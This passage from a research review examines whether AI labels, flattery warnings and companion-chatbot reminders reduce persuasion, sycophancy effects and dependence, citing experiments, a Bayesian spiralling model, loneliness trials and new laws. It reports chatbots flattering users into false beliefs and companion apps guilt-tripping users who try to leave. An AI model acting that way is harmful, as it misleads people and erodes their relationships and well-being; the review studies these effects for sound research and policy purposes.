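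A warning can also remove a large share of a chatbot's influence while preventing only a small change, if that influence was small to begin with. For the political warnings, the share is uncertain because it depends on the calculation. Orchinik and Rand calculated a percentage for each topic and type of argument, then averaged them to get 48%. Dividing the warnings' average effect of 2.06 points by the average change without a warning, 8.42 points, gives only 24%.

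Both figures may be wrong. Averaging percentages makes sense when topics differ a lot in how far people move, but it can give too much weight to large reductions, because a control group that happens to move a long way makes the percentage look both bigger and more precise. The 24% may be too low. The chatbot argued against everyone who had a clear starting view, and people who give extreme answers tend to give milder ones when asked again, even without a chatbot. If two of the 8.42 points came from this drift, the warnings removed about 32% of the actual persuasion.

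For quarrels, the two flattery warnings together removed about 13% of the difference Cheng and colleagues found in how right people felt after talking to an affirming rather than a disapproving chatbot (interval roughly −2% to 29%). If disapproval accounted for half of that difference, the warnings removed about 27% of the half due to affirmation. Both figures assume that affirmation had the same effect in both experiments, which is plausible because they used the same kind of chatbot and eight-turn conversation.

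| Notice | Effect on belief (d) | Share of the chatbot's influence removed |
|---|---|---|
| Identity label, policy chat | About 0 | None detected |
| Intent disclosure, policy chat | 0.25 | About half |
| Warnings about persuasion, political chat | About 0.08 | 48%, or 24% from the average changes |
| Warnings about flattery, own quarrel | 0.08–0.09 | 13%, or 27% if half the gap came from disapproval |

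Depending on these choices, the political warnings ranged from no more effective than the flattery warnings to nearly four times as effective. The intent disclosure had a larger effect than the flattery warnings by about 0.16 standard deviations, with an interval from roughly 0.04 to 0.29, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. It could still come from the type of notice rather than the topic, because nobody in the quarrel experiment saw an intent disclosure.

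### Arguing with a chatbot that agrees

People who expect someone to try to persuade them can prepare to argue back. Orchinik and Rand cite Wood and Quinn's *Forewarned and forearmed?* (2003), which combined earlier research on warnings of persuasion, to support the idea that recognising persuasive intent creates resistance. But arguing back takes effort, and people may make that effort only when they dislike what they are hearing. A man who opposes new flats on his street will gladly look for flaws in the case for them, but the user who left her friend out of a trip may not want to look for flaws in a defence of her own behaviour.

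If this is right, warnings should work only against unwelcome claims. Marvel and Ju's result fits, because their labels failed when chatbots agreed with people's politics, while Orchinik and Rand's warnings worked when chatbots disagreed. However, the two teams used different notices, and one measured overconfidence while the other measured attitudes.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment offers a better test because the chatbot argued for the assigned policy whether or not people already supported it. Afterwards, people rated from 1 to 7 how far they had looked for flaws in its arguments, argued back in their heads and thought of contradictory information. Supporters did this much less than opponents, but the disclosure raised both groups' ratings. Compared with no label, it raised them by an estimated 0.78 points for people completely opposed to the policy and 0.50 points for those completely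 in favour, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

This counts against the simplest version of the explanation, since people evidently can argue with a chatbot that agrees with them. The test covered anger and arguing back, though, so it doesn't show that the disclosure protected supporters' attitudes as well as it protected opponents'. The card also told supporters that the chatbot would try to increase their support for the policy. A user whose chatbot simply agrees with her feels less pushed.

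### Praise that seems earned

People who have been warned about flattery can still believe that a particular compliment is accurate. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people may not think the warning applies to them, and mention the *third-person effect*, in which people accept that a bias affects others but doubt that it affects themselves. The political disclosure was harder to dismiss in this way, because people read what the chatbot would argue before they had typed anything.

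*Invisible Saboteurs* shows that general knowledge of flattery may help little. In the study, 24 machine learning beginners tried to fix faulty programs, once with a chatbot that endorsed their misconceptions and once with a chatbot that corrected them. Their beliefs became more accurate only with the correcting chatbot. Yet they rated the two as equally helpful and reliable, and 17 of them failed to identify the flattery, though five of those 17 noticed some other difference, such as formatting or tone.

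In interviews afterwards, 12 participants said chatbots they had used elsewhere changed their answers to agree with them. Eight of them had not noticed the same kind of flattery in the experiment, even though they already knew roughly what they would have learned from a behaviour warning. Even a participant who noticed that the endorsing chatbot "just validated my ideas" thought the wording of the questions might have been the reason.

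No one warned the participants during the task, and a timely reminder might have helped them use what they knew. Bad advice is also easier to notice when fixing a program than when handling a quarrel, because a program that still doesn't work is a sign that the advice was bad. A user can follow bad advice about a friend for months without finding out.

One result of the warning experiment doesn't fit this explanation so well. Ibrahim and colleagues asked people how objective the chatbot's replies had seemed "in this conversation", and the warnings lowered those ratings slightly. So people applied the warning to their own case at least a little. To find out whether they exempted themselves from most of the warning, researchers would also need to ask how objective the chatbot would be with someone else.

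### Feeling understood

Ibrahim and colleagues' warnings mainly addressed people's considered opinion of the chatbot. Affirmation may instead work by making people feel understood and cared for, and the warnings did not change those feelings. This resembles the dual-attitudes account of flattery, in which the pleasant first reaction persists after people correct their opinion.

The evidence for this explanation is thin. Feeling understood and feeling in the right both changed little, but that doesn't show that one causes the other. A warmer tone did not clearly change how right Cheng and colleagues' participants felt, and in research Hedrih describes, one-sided facts changed attitudes more than validation did. The explanation could still hold if agreement makes people feel understood whatever the tone, but then it would be hard to separate the effect of that comfort from the effect of the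 arguments that come with the agreement.

Ibrahim and colleagues also mention that a label might backfire by giving people a false sense that they understand the system, which could lead them to rely on it more. Their results offer little support for this, since the warnings lowered people's trust in the chatbot's performance.

### Why knowing about flattery may not be enough

All these explanations attribute the failure to something a more careful user might avoid. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, built a mathematical model of a user who makes no mistakes in reasoning. She updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule, which gives the correct way to combine an earlier belief with new evidence. In their example, she wants to know whether vaccines are safe, and each round of conversation has four steps:

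1. She voices an opinion, choosing it at random in proportion to her current beliefs. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are safe, she says so 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot looks up some relevant facts, such as the day's headlines.
3. It tells her about one of them. An impartial chatbot picks at random, and a sycophantic one picks whatever best supports the opinion she has just voiced.
4. She updates her belief and the next round begins.

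If H is the claim that vaccines are dangerous (or the claim that they are safe), the update rule is

new p(H) ∝ p′(reply | facts) × p(facts | H) × old p(H)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The user adds this up over all the facts the chatbot might have found, and then rescales the results so that her beliefs in the two claims sum to 1. The term p′ is her idea of how the chatbot chooses its replies, and this is the part that a warning should change. A user who knows nothing about flattery assumes that the chatbot chooses at random.

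Chandra and colleagues let the chatbot find two facts per round. If vaccines are safe, each fact has a 60% chance of being reassuring and a 40% chance of being worrying. If they are dangerous, the chances are reversed. The table shows how often the user would hear a worrying fact from a chatbot that never lies.

| What is true | How the chatbot chooses | After she says "dangerous" | After she says "safe" |
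|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines are safe | At random | 40% | 40% |
| Vaccines are safe | To please her | 64% | 16% |
| Vaccines are dangerous | At random | 60% | 60% |
| Vaccines are dangerous | To please her | 84% | 36% |

A sycophantic chatbot can agree with her fears unless both facts are reassuring, which happens 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time, so it can agree with them the other 64% of the time.

Suppose the user starts out 50% sure that vaccines are dangerous, says that she is worried about them, and hears a worrying fact. If she trusts the chatbot, she compares 60% with 40% and becomes 60% sure. If she knows that it always flatters her, she compares 84% with 64% and becomes 84 ÷ (84 + 64), or about 57%, sure. Knowing this reduces the shift from ten points to seven. She would be wrong to reduce it to zero, because the fact is true and still some evidence of danger.

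Small shifts add up. If a user voices the same worry five times and hears a worrying fact each time, she ends up 88% sure that vaccines are dangerous if she trusts the chatbot, and 80% sure if she knows about the flattery. If vaccines are safe, this would happen 1% of the time with an impartial chatbot and 11% of the time with a flattering one.

A real user who has read a warning is in a worse position, because she knows only that the chatbot *may* flatter her. If she keeps saying that vaccines are dangerous, she would hear worrying facts 64% of the time if vaccines were safe and the chatbot flattered her, and 60% of the time if they were dangerous and it was impartial, so she could hardly tell the two cases apart. She would have to try saying that vaccines are safe, because she would then hear worrying facts 16% of the time in the first case and 60% in the second. Few people would test a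 chatbot this way, for example by spending half the conversation defending a friend they came to complain about.

She also has to know how many facts the chatbot had to choose from. If it had ten instead of two, it could nearly always find one that suited her, so she should give that fact almost no weight. The estimators in the coin-jar experiments had a similar problem, because they knew the advice was inflated but not by how much.

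Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of several rates of flattery. They counted how often users became at least 99% sure of something false, which they call catastrophic delusional spiralling. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. When the chatbot flattered the user in every reply and could invent facts, it happened to half of the users who knew nothing about flattery.

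Users who knew how the flattery worked, but had to infer how often the chatbot did it, were much safer. When it flattered them in 10–50% of its replies, they still spiralled more often than they would have with an impartial chatbot. At higher rates, the flattery became easy to spot and users spiralled less often. A chatbot that only selected true facts misled informed users more often than one that made facts up, probably because its flattery was harder to detect.

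The remaining risk is lower than the paper's title might suggest. When a claim is false, an ideal reasoner's odds in its favour don't rise on average. So if she starts at even odds, she can reach 99% confidence in the falsehood in at most about one conversation in 99, averaged over the rates of flattery she considers possible. Chandra and colleagues reasonably reply that even a very small percentage of a billion users is a lot of people. But in their model, knowing about flattery removes most of the danger of a long conversation.

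The model therefore suggests that a warning should make some difference, though only a modest one, after a short conversation in which the user tells only one side of the story, roughly as Ibrahim and colleagues' participants did. A warning should help more if the user understands exactly how the chatbot selects its replies and sometimes tests it with the opposite view, but a one-sentence banner provides neither that understanding nor the test.

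Real users may also reason much worse than the model's ideal user. Chandra and colleagues mention Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to believe that he was trapped in a false universe, and Allan Brooks, who thought he had made a mathematical discovery. Both eventually suspected their chatbots of flattering them, but continued to spiral. The model only shows that someone can know about flattery, reason correctly and still occasionally end up with a false belief, so it can't show why Torres and Brooks continued to spiral.

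### Evidence chosen to fit a guess

Batista and Griffiths used a similar model but assumed that the user doesn't know about the bias. Their chatbot doesn't select facts about the world. It generates examples that would be typical if the user's guess were correct. Averaged over the guesses a user might make and the examples she might then see,

average p(guess | example) = p(guess)

so the conversation brings people no closer to the truth. Imagine 100 people who think two rules are equally likely. About 50 guess the first rule and see examples that fit it, and the others guess the second and see examples that fit that one. Everyone becomes more confident, but the group is as divided as before.

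If the examples depend only on the user's guess, they would look the same whatever the truth was, so users who knew this could protect themselves completely by ignoring them. Chandra and colleagues' truthful flatterer is harder to deal with because its facts are biased but still informative.

To test their model, Batista and Griffiths showed 557 people the numbers 2-4-6 and asked them to work out the rule. The rule was that all the numbers were even, but people tend to guess something narrower, such as "increases by two". In each of three rounds, participants guessed the rule, rated their confidence from 0 to 100 and received another sequence from a version of GPT-5.1.

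| How the chatbot behaved | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Gave random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Gave sequences that broke the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Praised the person's thinking | 11.8% | – |
| Gave sequences that fitted the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Had no special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

It is uncertain how much confidence fell among people who saw random numbers, because 16% of them never gave a final rating, compared with 2% of those who saw only fitting sequences. The difference in how many people found the rule is more useful. People who used the chatbot that praised them found the rule at least as often as those who used the ordinary one, so praise doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle. People failed because they never saw a sequence like 8-2-40, which would have ruled out their guess, and a warning about flattery wouldn't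 have shown them one.

This suggests another reason why notices might work better in politics. A person who learns that a chatbot is arguing for one side can often recall arguments for the other, because she has heard them on the news or from relatives. The intent disclosure in the UK experiment seems to have prompted people to do this. A user who has quarrelled with a friend has less to recall, because she never knew most of the evidence for the friend's side.

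### An experiment to separate the explanations

The existing experiments changed the subject, the direction of the argument and the type of notice all at once. A better experiment would vary them separately. Participants would bring either a political opinion or a real quarrel and rate how sure they were of their position. They would then talk to a chatbot that affirmed that position, opposed it or stayed neutral. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* has a suitable neutral chatbot, which presents several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing.

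Some participants would see no notice, some a behaviour warning and some an intent disclosure quoting the chatbot's instructions. Both notices would have the same format and appear for the same length of time. Some of the affirming chatbots would make their arguments coldly and others warmly. After the chat, participants would rate their position again. Researchers would measure each chatbot's influence relative to the neutral chatbot's, then calculate how much of that influence each notice had removed.

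Before that final rating, some participants would also see what the same chatbot said to someone on the other side. In politics, this would be a person with the opposite opinion. In a quarrel, researchers could give the chatbot the story as the friend might tell it.

| Explanation | What the experiment should find |
|---|---|
| The contrast is mostly a matter of units | Each notice removes a similar share of influence in every condition |
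| Intent disclosures simply tell people more | They beat behaviour warnings in quarrels too |
| People argue back only against unwelcome claims | Notices work when the chatbot opposes people and fail when it affirms them, whatever the subject |
| People think their own praise was earned | They expect the chatbot to be biased towards other users but not towards them |
| Influence runs through feeling understood | Cold affirmation persuades less than warm affirmation with the same arguments |
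| People lack the missing evidence | Seeing the reply to the other side changes beliefs more than any notice |

More than one of these explanations could be true. People might argue less against welcome claims and also lack the evidence to do it well.

If affirmation makes people surer by about 0.3 standard deviations compared with a neutral chatbot, a notice that halved this effect would reduce it by 0.15. Detecting that reduction four times out of five would need a large experiment, with roughly 700 people in each group compared. Asking people for their views both before and after the chat would lower this to about 380 per group, if their first answers explained 45% of the variation in their final ones, as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr assumed when planning their experiment.

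Showing people the chatbot's reply to the friend they quarreled with would reveal that the chatbot flatters everyone, but it would also give them new arguments. To separate these effects, another group could see the chatbot approve of both sides in a stranger's quarrel, which would teach them just as much about the chatbot but nothing about their own friend's side. If this group became less sure that they had been right, knowing about the flattery would be enough to reduce their confidence. If only the people who had read the friend's version changed their minds, a better warning label probably wouldn't help much.

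## Whether reminders reduce dependence or do harm

Users who have learned to distrust a flattering chatbot may still go back to it, and may talk to their friends less as a result. Most experiments with labels ended before either could happen.

Dependence can take several forms, which don't always occur together. People may say they would use a chatbot again, keep using it for weeks without being asked to, feel distressed without it, or see less of other people. Of these, Ibrahim and colleagues measured only how likely people said they were to return, which their warnings slightly lowered.

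*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a trial in which people spent three weeks either chatting with Replika, a companion app, or playing word games. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), Replika had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and the word games were more habit-forming at a follow-up four weeks later. Few people worry about dependence on word games, so a habit alone isn't evidence of harm. The trial had only 183 participants, so it would often have missed an effect on loneliness smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations.

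### Three weeks with an affirming chatbot

Ibrahim and Cheng also worked on *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, which covers five studies with 3,075 people. The longest study followed 1,364 Americans in four groups for three weeks. Three groups had 12 conversations each with an affirming, neutral or challenging chatbot, and the fourth had no chatbot. The conversations were about situations in which affirmation could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

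Each week, participants rated how inclined they were to take personal problems to their chatbot and to close friends and family. They still preferred people, but the gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale with the affirming chatbot than with the neutral one (d = 0.19). The difference appeared early and lasted all three weeks. It was not clearly larger among people with weaker social networks.

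People with the affirming chatbot were also less satisfied with their real-world social interactions, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 for the neutral chatbot (d = 0.20). They didn't spend noticeably less time with others. The group without a chatbot didn't take the weekly surveys, so the affirming chatbot may have lowered satisfaction or the neutral one may have raised it.

The researchers suggest that the affirming chatbot made friends look worse by comparison. People with the neutral chatbot felt 0.56 points more understood by the people in their lives than by the chatbot. With the affirming chatbot, the gap was 0.13 points, and this smaller gap statistically accounted for 41% of the difference in satisfaction. That fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because someone having a bad month with her friends would probably give low ratings on both questions.

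A single conversation with a chatbot can also change what people expect from a friend. In another of the studies, 592 people discussed a problem with an affirming or neutral chatbot and then imagined raising it with someone close to them. Those who had talked to the affirming chatbot expected to need more effort to make that person understand (d = 0.18) and were more likely to feel they had already talked about the problem enough (d = 0.26). The three-week study found no withdrawal, although these reactions could plausibly lead to it.

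In the last study, 500 people tried all three kinds of chatbot without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the affirming one. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice. This is a problem for behaviour warnings, because people who return mainly to feel understood can accept the warning and still have that reason to return. Each trial conversation lasted only three exchanges, though, and people might value good advice more after following some bad advice.

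### Liking a chatbot less and missing it more

Addiction researchers distinguish liking something from wanting it, because people sometimes keep seeking an experience they enjoy less and less. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, looked for this pattern in 2,028 UK adults, who were to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the internal activity of a Llama model to produce five versions, ranging from cold and formal to very friendly and eager for a relationship. Their tests showed that making the model warmer this way also made it more sycophantic.

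At first, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had fallen to 4 points. But people who talked to the warm versions reported 6.0 points more sadness when each week's conversations ended, and were 5.8 points more interested in AI companionship at the end of the month. People were most attached to the moderately warm version. The warm versions improved people's mood slightly more after each conversation, but made no discernible difference to their emotional or social health over the month.

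Kirk and colleagues also classified 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency, because they liked the chatbot less over time but became sadder about parting from it. That figure is less alarming than it looks. About 41% of participants came to like the chatbot less and about 68% became sadder about parting, so 28% would have shown both changes by chance if the two were unrelated. The comparison between versions is more informative, and implies that the warm versions raised the share of people with this pattern by about four percentage points.

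At the end of the trial, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. This is a better measure of attachment than a rating, but some may have done it just to be polite. Neither this trial nor the three-week one can show how often people would have come back unprompted, because the researchers paid them to complete a fixed schedule.

### Whether using chatbots makes people lonelier

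If chatbots make people lonelier, a reminder that gets them to log off could help even if they dislike being reminded. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a four-week trial in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot. The researchers randomised whether participants typed or spoke to it and what kinds of topics they discussed. Neither had a significant effect on loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, whichever version they had.

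The result for heavy users may mean that chatbots harm people, that people who are already struggling use them more, or both. Hedrih (2026) describes a separate 12-month study of adults in four English-speaking countries, in which loneliness seemed to lead people to use chatbots, and chatbot use then seemed to make them lonelier.

*Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026) avoided this problem by randomising use itself. About half of a large sample of French adults were asked to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool for 28 days, while the rest carried on as usual. The conversations made people lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed, and they ate dinner alone more often. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that participants nevertheless found the conversations pleasant, so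 enjoyment was a poor guide to the effect.

With 12,365 people, the trial could detect differences of about 0.05 standard deviations, so a statistically clear increase in loneliness may still be small. The chatbot also may not be the only cause. Fréget suggests that the conversations sometimes reinforced grievances or prolonged rumination, and a daily instruction to write about personal matters might do the same if people wrote in a diary. Similarly, Kirk and colleagues found that people who discussed emotional subjects with the chatbot ended the month in slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics (by 0.06 standard deviations).

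*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) tested the reverse by paying people to stay off AI assistants, and found the effects stated in its title. Its researchers also planned a follow-up two weeks after the final survey to ask about messages, sessions and time spent. That is much closer to measuring dependence than asking people whether they expect to return. But all 2,895 people they randomised had agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded many who would have found it hardest.

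### Attached to something they know is software

People who install a companion app know that it is software, and many become attached anyway. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026) examined posts by users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters. About a fifth of the posts (4,432) described emotional attachment. People who post about a chatbot are probably more involved with it than most users, so the figure doesn't show how common attachment is. Some users were upset because they knew the chatbot wasn't real. One user wished that a chatbot's claims to be real were true, and was distressed by knowing that they weren't.

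This user would have learned nothing new from a reminder, and it might have made the contradiction more painful. But the contradiction began when the chatbot claimed to be real, and a notice elsewhere on the screen would not have removed that claim.

Attachment can also fade without reminders. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed Character.AI users for about a year and found that sustained companionship predicted less contact with people and, through that, lower well-being. Of the 439 who answered the second survey, 108 had stopped using chatbots altogether. The share among all 1,182 original participants could be quite different, since nearly two-thirds of them didn't answer that survey.

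### How a reminder might hurt

Laestadius and her co-author, Celeste Campos-Castillo of Michigan State University, make the strongest case against mandatory reminders. Their argument has several parts:

1. People who seek out a companion chatbot already know that it isn't human, so a reminder won't stop them becoming attached.
2. Some confide in it because it isn't human. They expect it not to judge them or turn others at school or work against them.
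3. Confiding makes people feel closer, so drawing attention to the chatbot's nature could strengthen their attachment.
4. For someone who feels alone, the same reminder could take away the comfort of the one companion she has.

According to UW-Milwaukee, Laestadius and Campos-Castillo think the risk depends on the conversation. A reminder during a chat about recipes is at worst a nuisance, but it could be cruel just after someone has written that nobody else listens to her.

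A reminder that appears on a timer can interrupt someone in crisis. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* cites an analysis of 3,200 mental health conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot, in which 37% contained messages about crises such as suicidal or homicidal thoughts. The same review also reports that when researchers sent more than 1,000 crisis messages to five companion apps, over half of the replies were unhelpful or risky. Interrupting a bad reply may do no harm, particularly if the notice directs the person to someone who can help.

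However, chatbots can give comfort that reminders might reduce. Sasin's *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* describes experiments in which a caring chatbot eased loneliness as much as talking to a person did. But in a trial with first-year students, texting a stranger reduced loneliness and a chatbot did not. The chatbot did seem to ease negative mood, and according to UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), the trial doesn't show that chatbots make people lonelier.

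Two claims in the harm argument are in some tension: that reminders do nothing because users already know what they say, and that reminders can make users confide more or feel more alone. If users already know the fact, a reminder could have these effects only by bringing it to mind at a particular moment. This is plausible, since a widow who knows her husband is dead can still be hurt by a letter addressed to him. But a reminder might also help in this way, for example by prompting someone to call her sister instead.

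Kirk and colleagues' trial contains the nearest thing to experimental evidence of harm. Of the people who said goodbye to the coldest chatbot, 15.8% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2.0–3.5% for the other versions. Coldness at an emotional moment apparently upset some people, though probably only about 30. A chatbot that is cold throughout also differs from a warm one with a notice above it.

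Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also warn that reminders could contribute to suicidal thoughts in extreme cases. They mention a message left by a young person who died, but the message doesn't show that a reminder played any part. An ordinary trial couldn't settle the question either, because if 1,000 people saw reminders and none had such a crisis, the true rate could still be as high as about three in 1,000. Nobody knows how likely this harm is, but its severity is a reason to be careful about the wording and timing of reminders.

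### The case for reminding people anyway

An opinion article in Undark (2025) calls for chatbots to remind users frequently during conversations, instead of only once, that they are talking to an AI with clear limits. The same proposal would have a chatbot that detects signs of crisis stop reinforcing delusions and direct the person to human support.

One argument for repeating reminders is that people's beliefs can change over time. After a month, Kirk and colleagues' participants with the warm chatbots believed more strongly than those with the cold ones that AI is actually conscious and has feelings (by 4.9 points out of 100), though most still didn't believe it. A long-term user may therefore learn more from a reminder than a new user would, at least if the reminder covers feelings as well as identity. New York's law requires companion chatbots to give such a reminder at least every three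 hours, including a statement that they are "unable to feel human emotion".

A reminder might also help just by interrupting. Someone who has been chatting since dinner may notice the time and go to bed, whatever the notice says. If so, a notice that doesn't mention AI might work as well, with less risk of hurting anyone. Companion apps can instead discourage users from leaving. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes an audit of six such apps, in which five responded to users' goodbyes with emotional manipulation, such as making them feel guilty, and these tactics increased engagement.

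None of this is evidence that reminders work. No trial appears to have randomly assigned people to repeated reminders or none and then measured their later use or well-being. In *Ask the expert* (Higley, 2026), Campos-Castillo says there is no clear evidence that reminders stop people from forming attachments. There is also no direct evidence that reminders harm people, so their supporters and critics are both extrapolating from studies of other questions.

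### Why one conversation can't settle it

The identity label in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment had no detectable effect, good or bad, but we can infer little from this about reminders on companion apps. The participants had just met the chatbot, so they had not yet formed a relationship that the label could harm or a habit that it could weaken.

Kirk and colleagues' second trial shows how much a study of a single conversation can miss. The 1,506 participants talked to one of the same chatbots in a single session and, about a month later, answered further questions. The table shows how many points out of 100 each condition added to their answers.

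| Outcome and comparison | One session | A month of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Wish for AI companionship, warm compared with cold chatbot | +1.3 (not significant) | +5.8 |
| Wish for AI companionship, emotional compared with political topics | +2.7 (not significant) | +7.5 |
| Belief that AI is conscious, warm compared with cold chatbot | +0.9 (not significant) | +4.9 |

The researchers didn't randomly assign people between the two trials, so the columns aren't perfectly comparable. The single conversation may also have had effects that wore off before the follow-up. But if differences as large as those between a warm and a cold chatbot have so little lasting effect after one session, one session with a banner can't show much about how the banner would affect attachment over months.

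Repeating the notice could also change its effect. Users may stop noticing it after a few times, as people seem to do with sponsorship labels, or it may annoy them more each time. A reminder could make someone sadder on the night she reads it but less lonely a month later, if it leads her to spend more time with other people, while someone who has nobody else to call might only become sadder.

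## What the findings mean for the design of labels and chatbots

New York already requires repeated reminders on companion chatbots, and California requires them for children, although no trial has yet tested them. The table lists the main rules and the outcome each one seems meant to change.

| Rule | What companies must tell users | Outcome it targets | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | That they are interacting with an AI, unless this is obvious | Appraisal and influence | Applies since August 2026 |
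| California SB 243 | Adults: that the chatbot isn't human, if they might otherwise think it was. Known minors: that it is an AI, with a reminder and a suggested break every three hours | Mistaken identity; for minors, probably dependence | Signed October 2025 |
| New York companion law | That they are not communicating with a human, at the start and at least every three hours | Dependence | In force since November 2025 |
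| New York S9051 | Nothing; it bans flattery and other features for minors | The chatbot's own behaviour | Signed October 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027 |

The EU's notice is an identity label. The European Commission's *Article 50* requires that people receive it by their first interaction with the system. In its July guidelines, the European Commission (2026) says the notice should help people avoid relying too much on AI and adjust how far they trust it. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

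An identity label is informative only to people who don't already know what they are talking to. The Commission argues that people can know chatbots exist without recognising one when they meet it, so it reads the exception for obvious cases narrowly. This is a good reason to label a helpdesk chat, where a customer may expect a person, but a weaker reason to label an app that people open to talk to an AI. In that setting, experiments found that labels had no detectable effect on trust or belief.

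Under SB 243 (California Legislature, *Companion chatbots*, 2025), adults get a notice only if a reasonable person would otherwise take the chatbot for a human. Minors get reminders that the chatbot is AI, along with suggestions to take a break, which could help even if the reminders don't. The final law leaves out two requirements from an earlier version described by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. That version would have given every user the reminders and made companies take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from offering unpredictable rewards or encouraging people to use them more.

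New York's reminder goes to both adults and children. An earlier version from the New York State Senate required a statement that the chatbot is "unable to feel human emotion", which might have told some long-term users something new. The section in force, in the New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025), requires only a statement that the user isn't communicating with a human. In BTPM's *NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes of minors and require disclaimers* (2025), Assemblymember Alex Bores accepts that users already know this, but he expects the reminder to interrupt people as they become attached.

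### A ban on flattery

The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) regulates what a chatbot does. It lists twelve "unsafe" features, including flattery or sycophancy, personal opinions, claims to feel human emotions, and encouragement to keep conversations secret. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 28 October.

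Although the law is about children, it will affect some adults. A company may offer the banned features only to users it has verified are adults, and until the state's detailed rules on age checks take effect, a user's own claim to be over 18 won't count. An adult who skips the check should therefore also get the version without flattery. The law covers general chatbots as well as companion apps, with exceptions such as customer service tools that can't discuss anything else.

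The bill doesn't define sycophancy, though a violation can cost up to $25,000. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, asks in Levy's article "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". Ye and colleagues' survey suggests that expert witnesses wouldn't settle that question, because one expert's ratings of sycophantic behaviour poorly predicted another's. A cautious company might remove warmth along with flattery, even though the experts on average didn't consider a positive tone sycophantic.

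Another banned feature is using personal information that the user gave more than twelve hours earlier. Banning this might make a chatbot feel less like a friend, but it would also stop the chatbot from recalling that a teenager had admitted the day before that she was partly to blame.

California has moved in a similar direction. According to Levy, a law signed in September 2026 requires chatbot developers to assess risks to children, show how they tried to remove those risks, and submit to an independent audit.

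None of the rules in the table requires a warning about flattery. Another New York bill, A9317, would require a warning about the emotional and psychological risks of chatbots that imitate human relationships. According to BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, the last action on the bill was a referral to committee in January 2026.

### What to put in a notice

A company that wanted to go beyond the law could choose between several kinds of notice.

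| Notice | Possible wording during a quarrel | Evidence from people |
|---|---|---|
| Identity label | "This chatbot is AI, not human." | No detectable effect on beliefs in quarrels or politics |
| Behaviour warning | "It may agree with you even when you are wrong." | Small or no effect in quarrels; a similar warning had a small effect in politics |
| Intent disclosure | "Its instructions are to treat what you did as justified." | Removed about half the influence in politics; not tried in the quarrel experiment |
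| Triggered notice | "This reply didn't consider your friend's side." | Not tried in either the political or the quarrel experiments |

The intent disclosure has the best results, but most companies couldn't copy it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot had instructions to persuade people, and the card quoted them. An ordinary chatbot flatters people without such instructions, so a card would have nothing to quote. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini with no special instructions. It agreed with users' stated views 72–80% of the time on three sets of questions where a neutral model would score about 50%.

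The company could instead publish test results, which would make its behaviour warning more specific than "may agree with you". Naveed and Fain also gave the model 1,591 quarrels twice, once from each side, and in 25% of them it told both people that they weren't at fault. A user who read that figure would have reason to suspect that the model could have told her friend the same thing.

A triggered notice would be more specific still, because it would apply to a particular reply. Its value depends on how well software can detect sycophancy. Suppose one reply in five is sycophantic, and a detector catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the others. Out of 100 replies, it would flag 16 that are sycophantic and 8 that are not, so a third of its warnings would be false alarms. Users might also assume that the 76 unflagged replies were fine, although four of them would be sycophantic.

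Detectors may also disagree with each other. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) had two AI models score the same replies using the same criteria, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave systematically higher sycophancy scores than GPT-5.

Even with a good detector, a company seems to have little reason to warn people about a sycophantic reply when it could rewrite the reply before anyone read it. Notices triggered by a detector make more sense for people who can't change the chatbot, such as the makers of a browser extension.

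### When to show it, and how often

The EU's notice appears at or before the first interaction, which may be months before the user mentions a quarrel. A notice that appears after the chatbot has taken her side is too late, because people tend to keep the reasons they have already absorbed. The best time may be just after she describes the quarrel and before she reads the reply. This is a guess, since Ibrahim and colleagues kept their banners up throughout the chat and didn't vary the timing.

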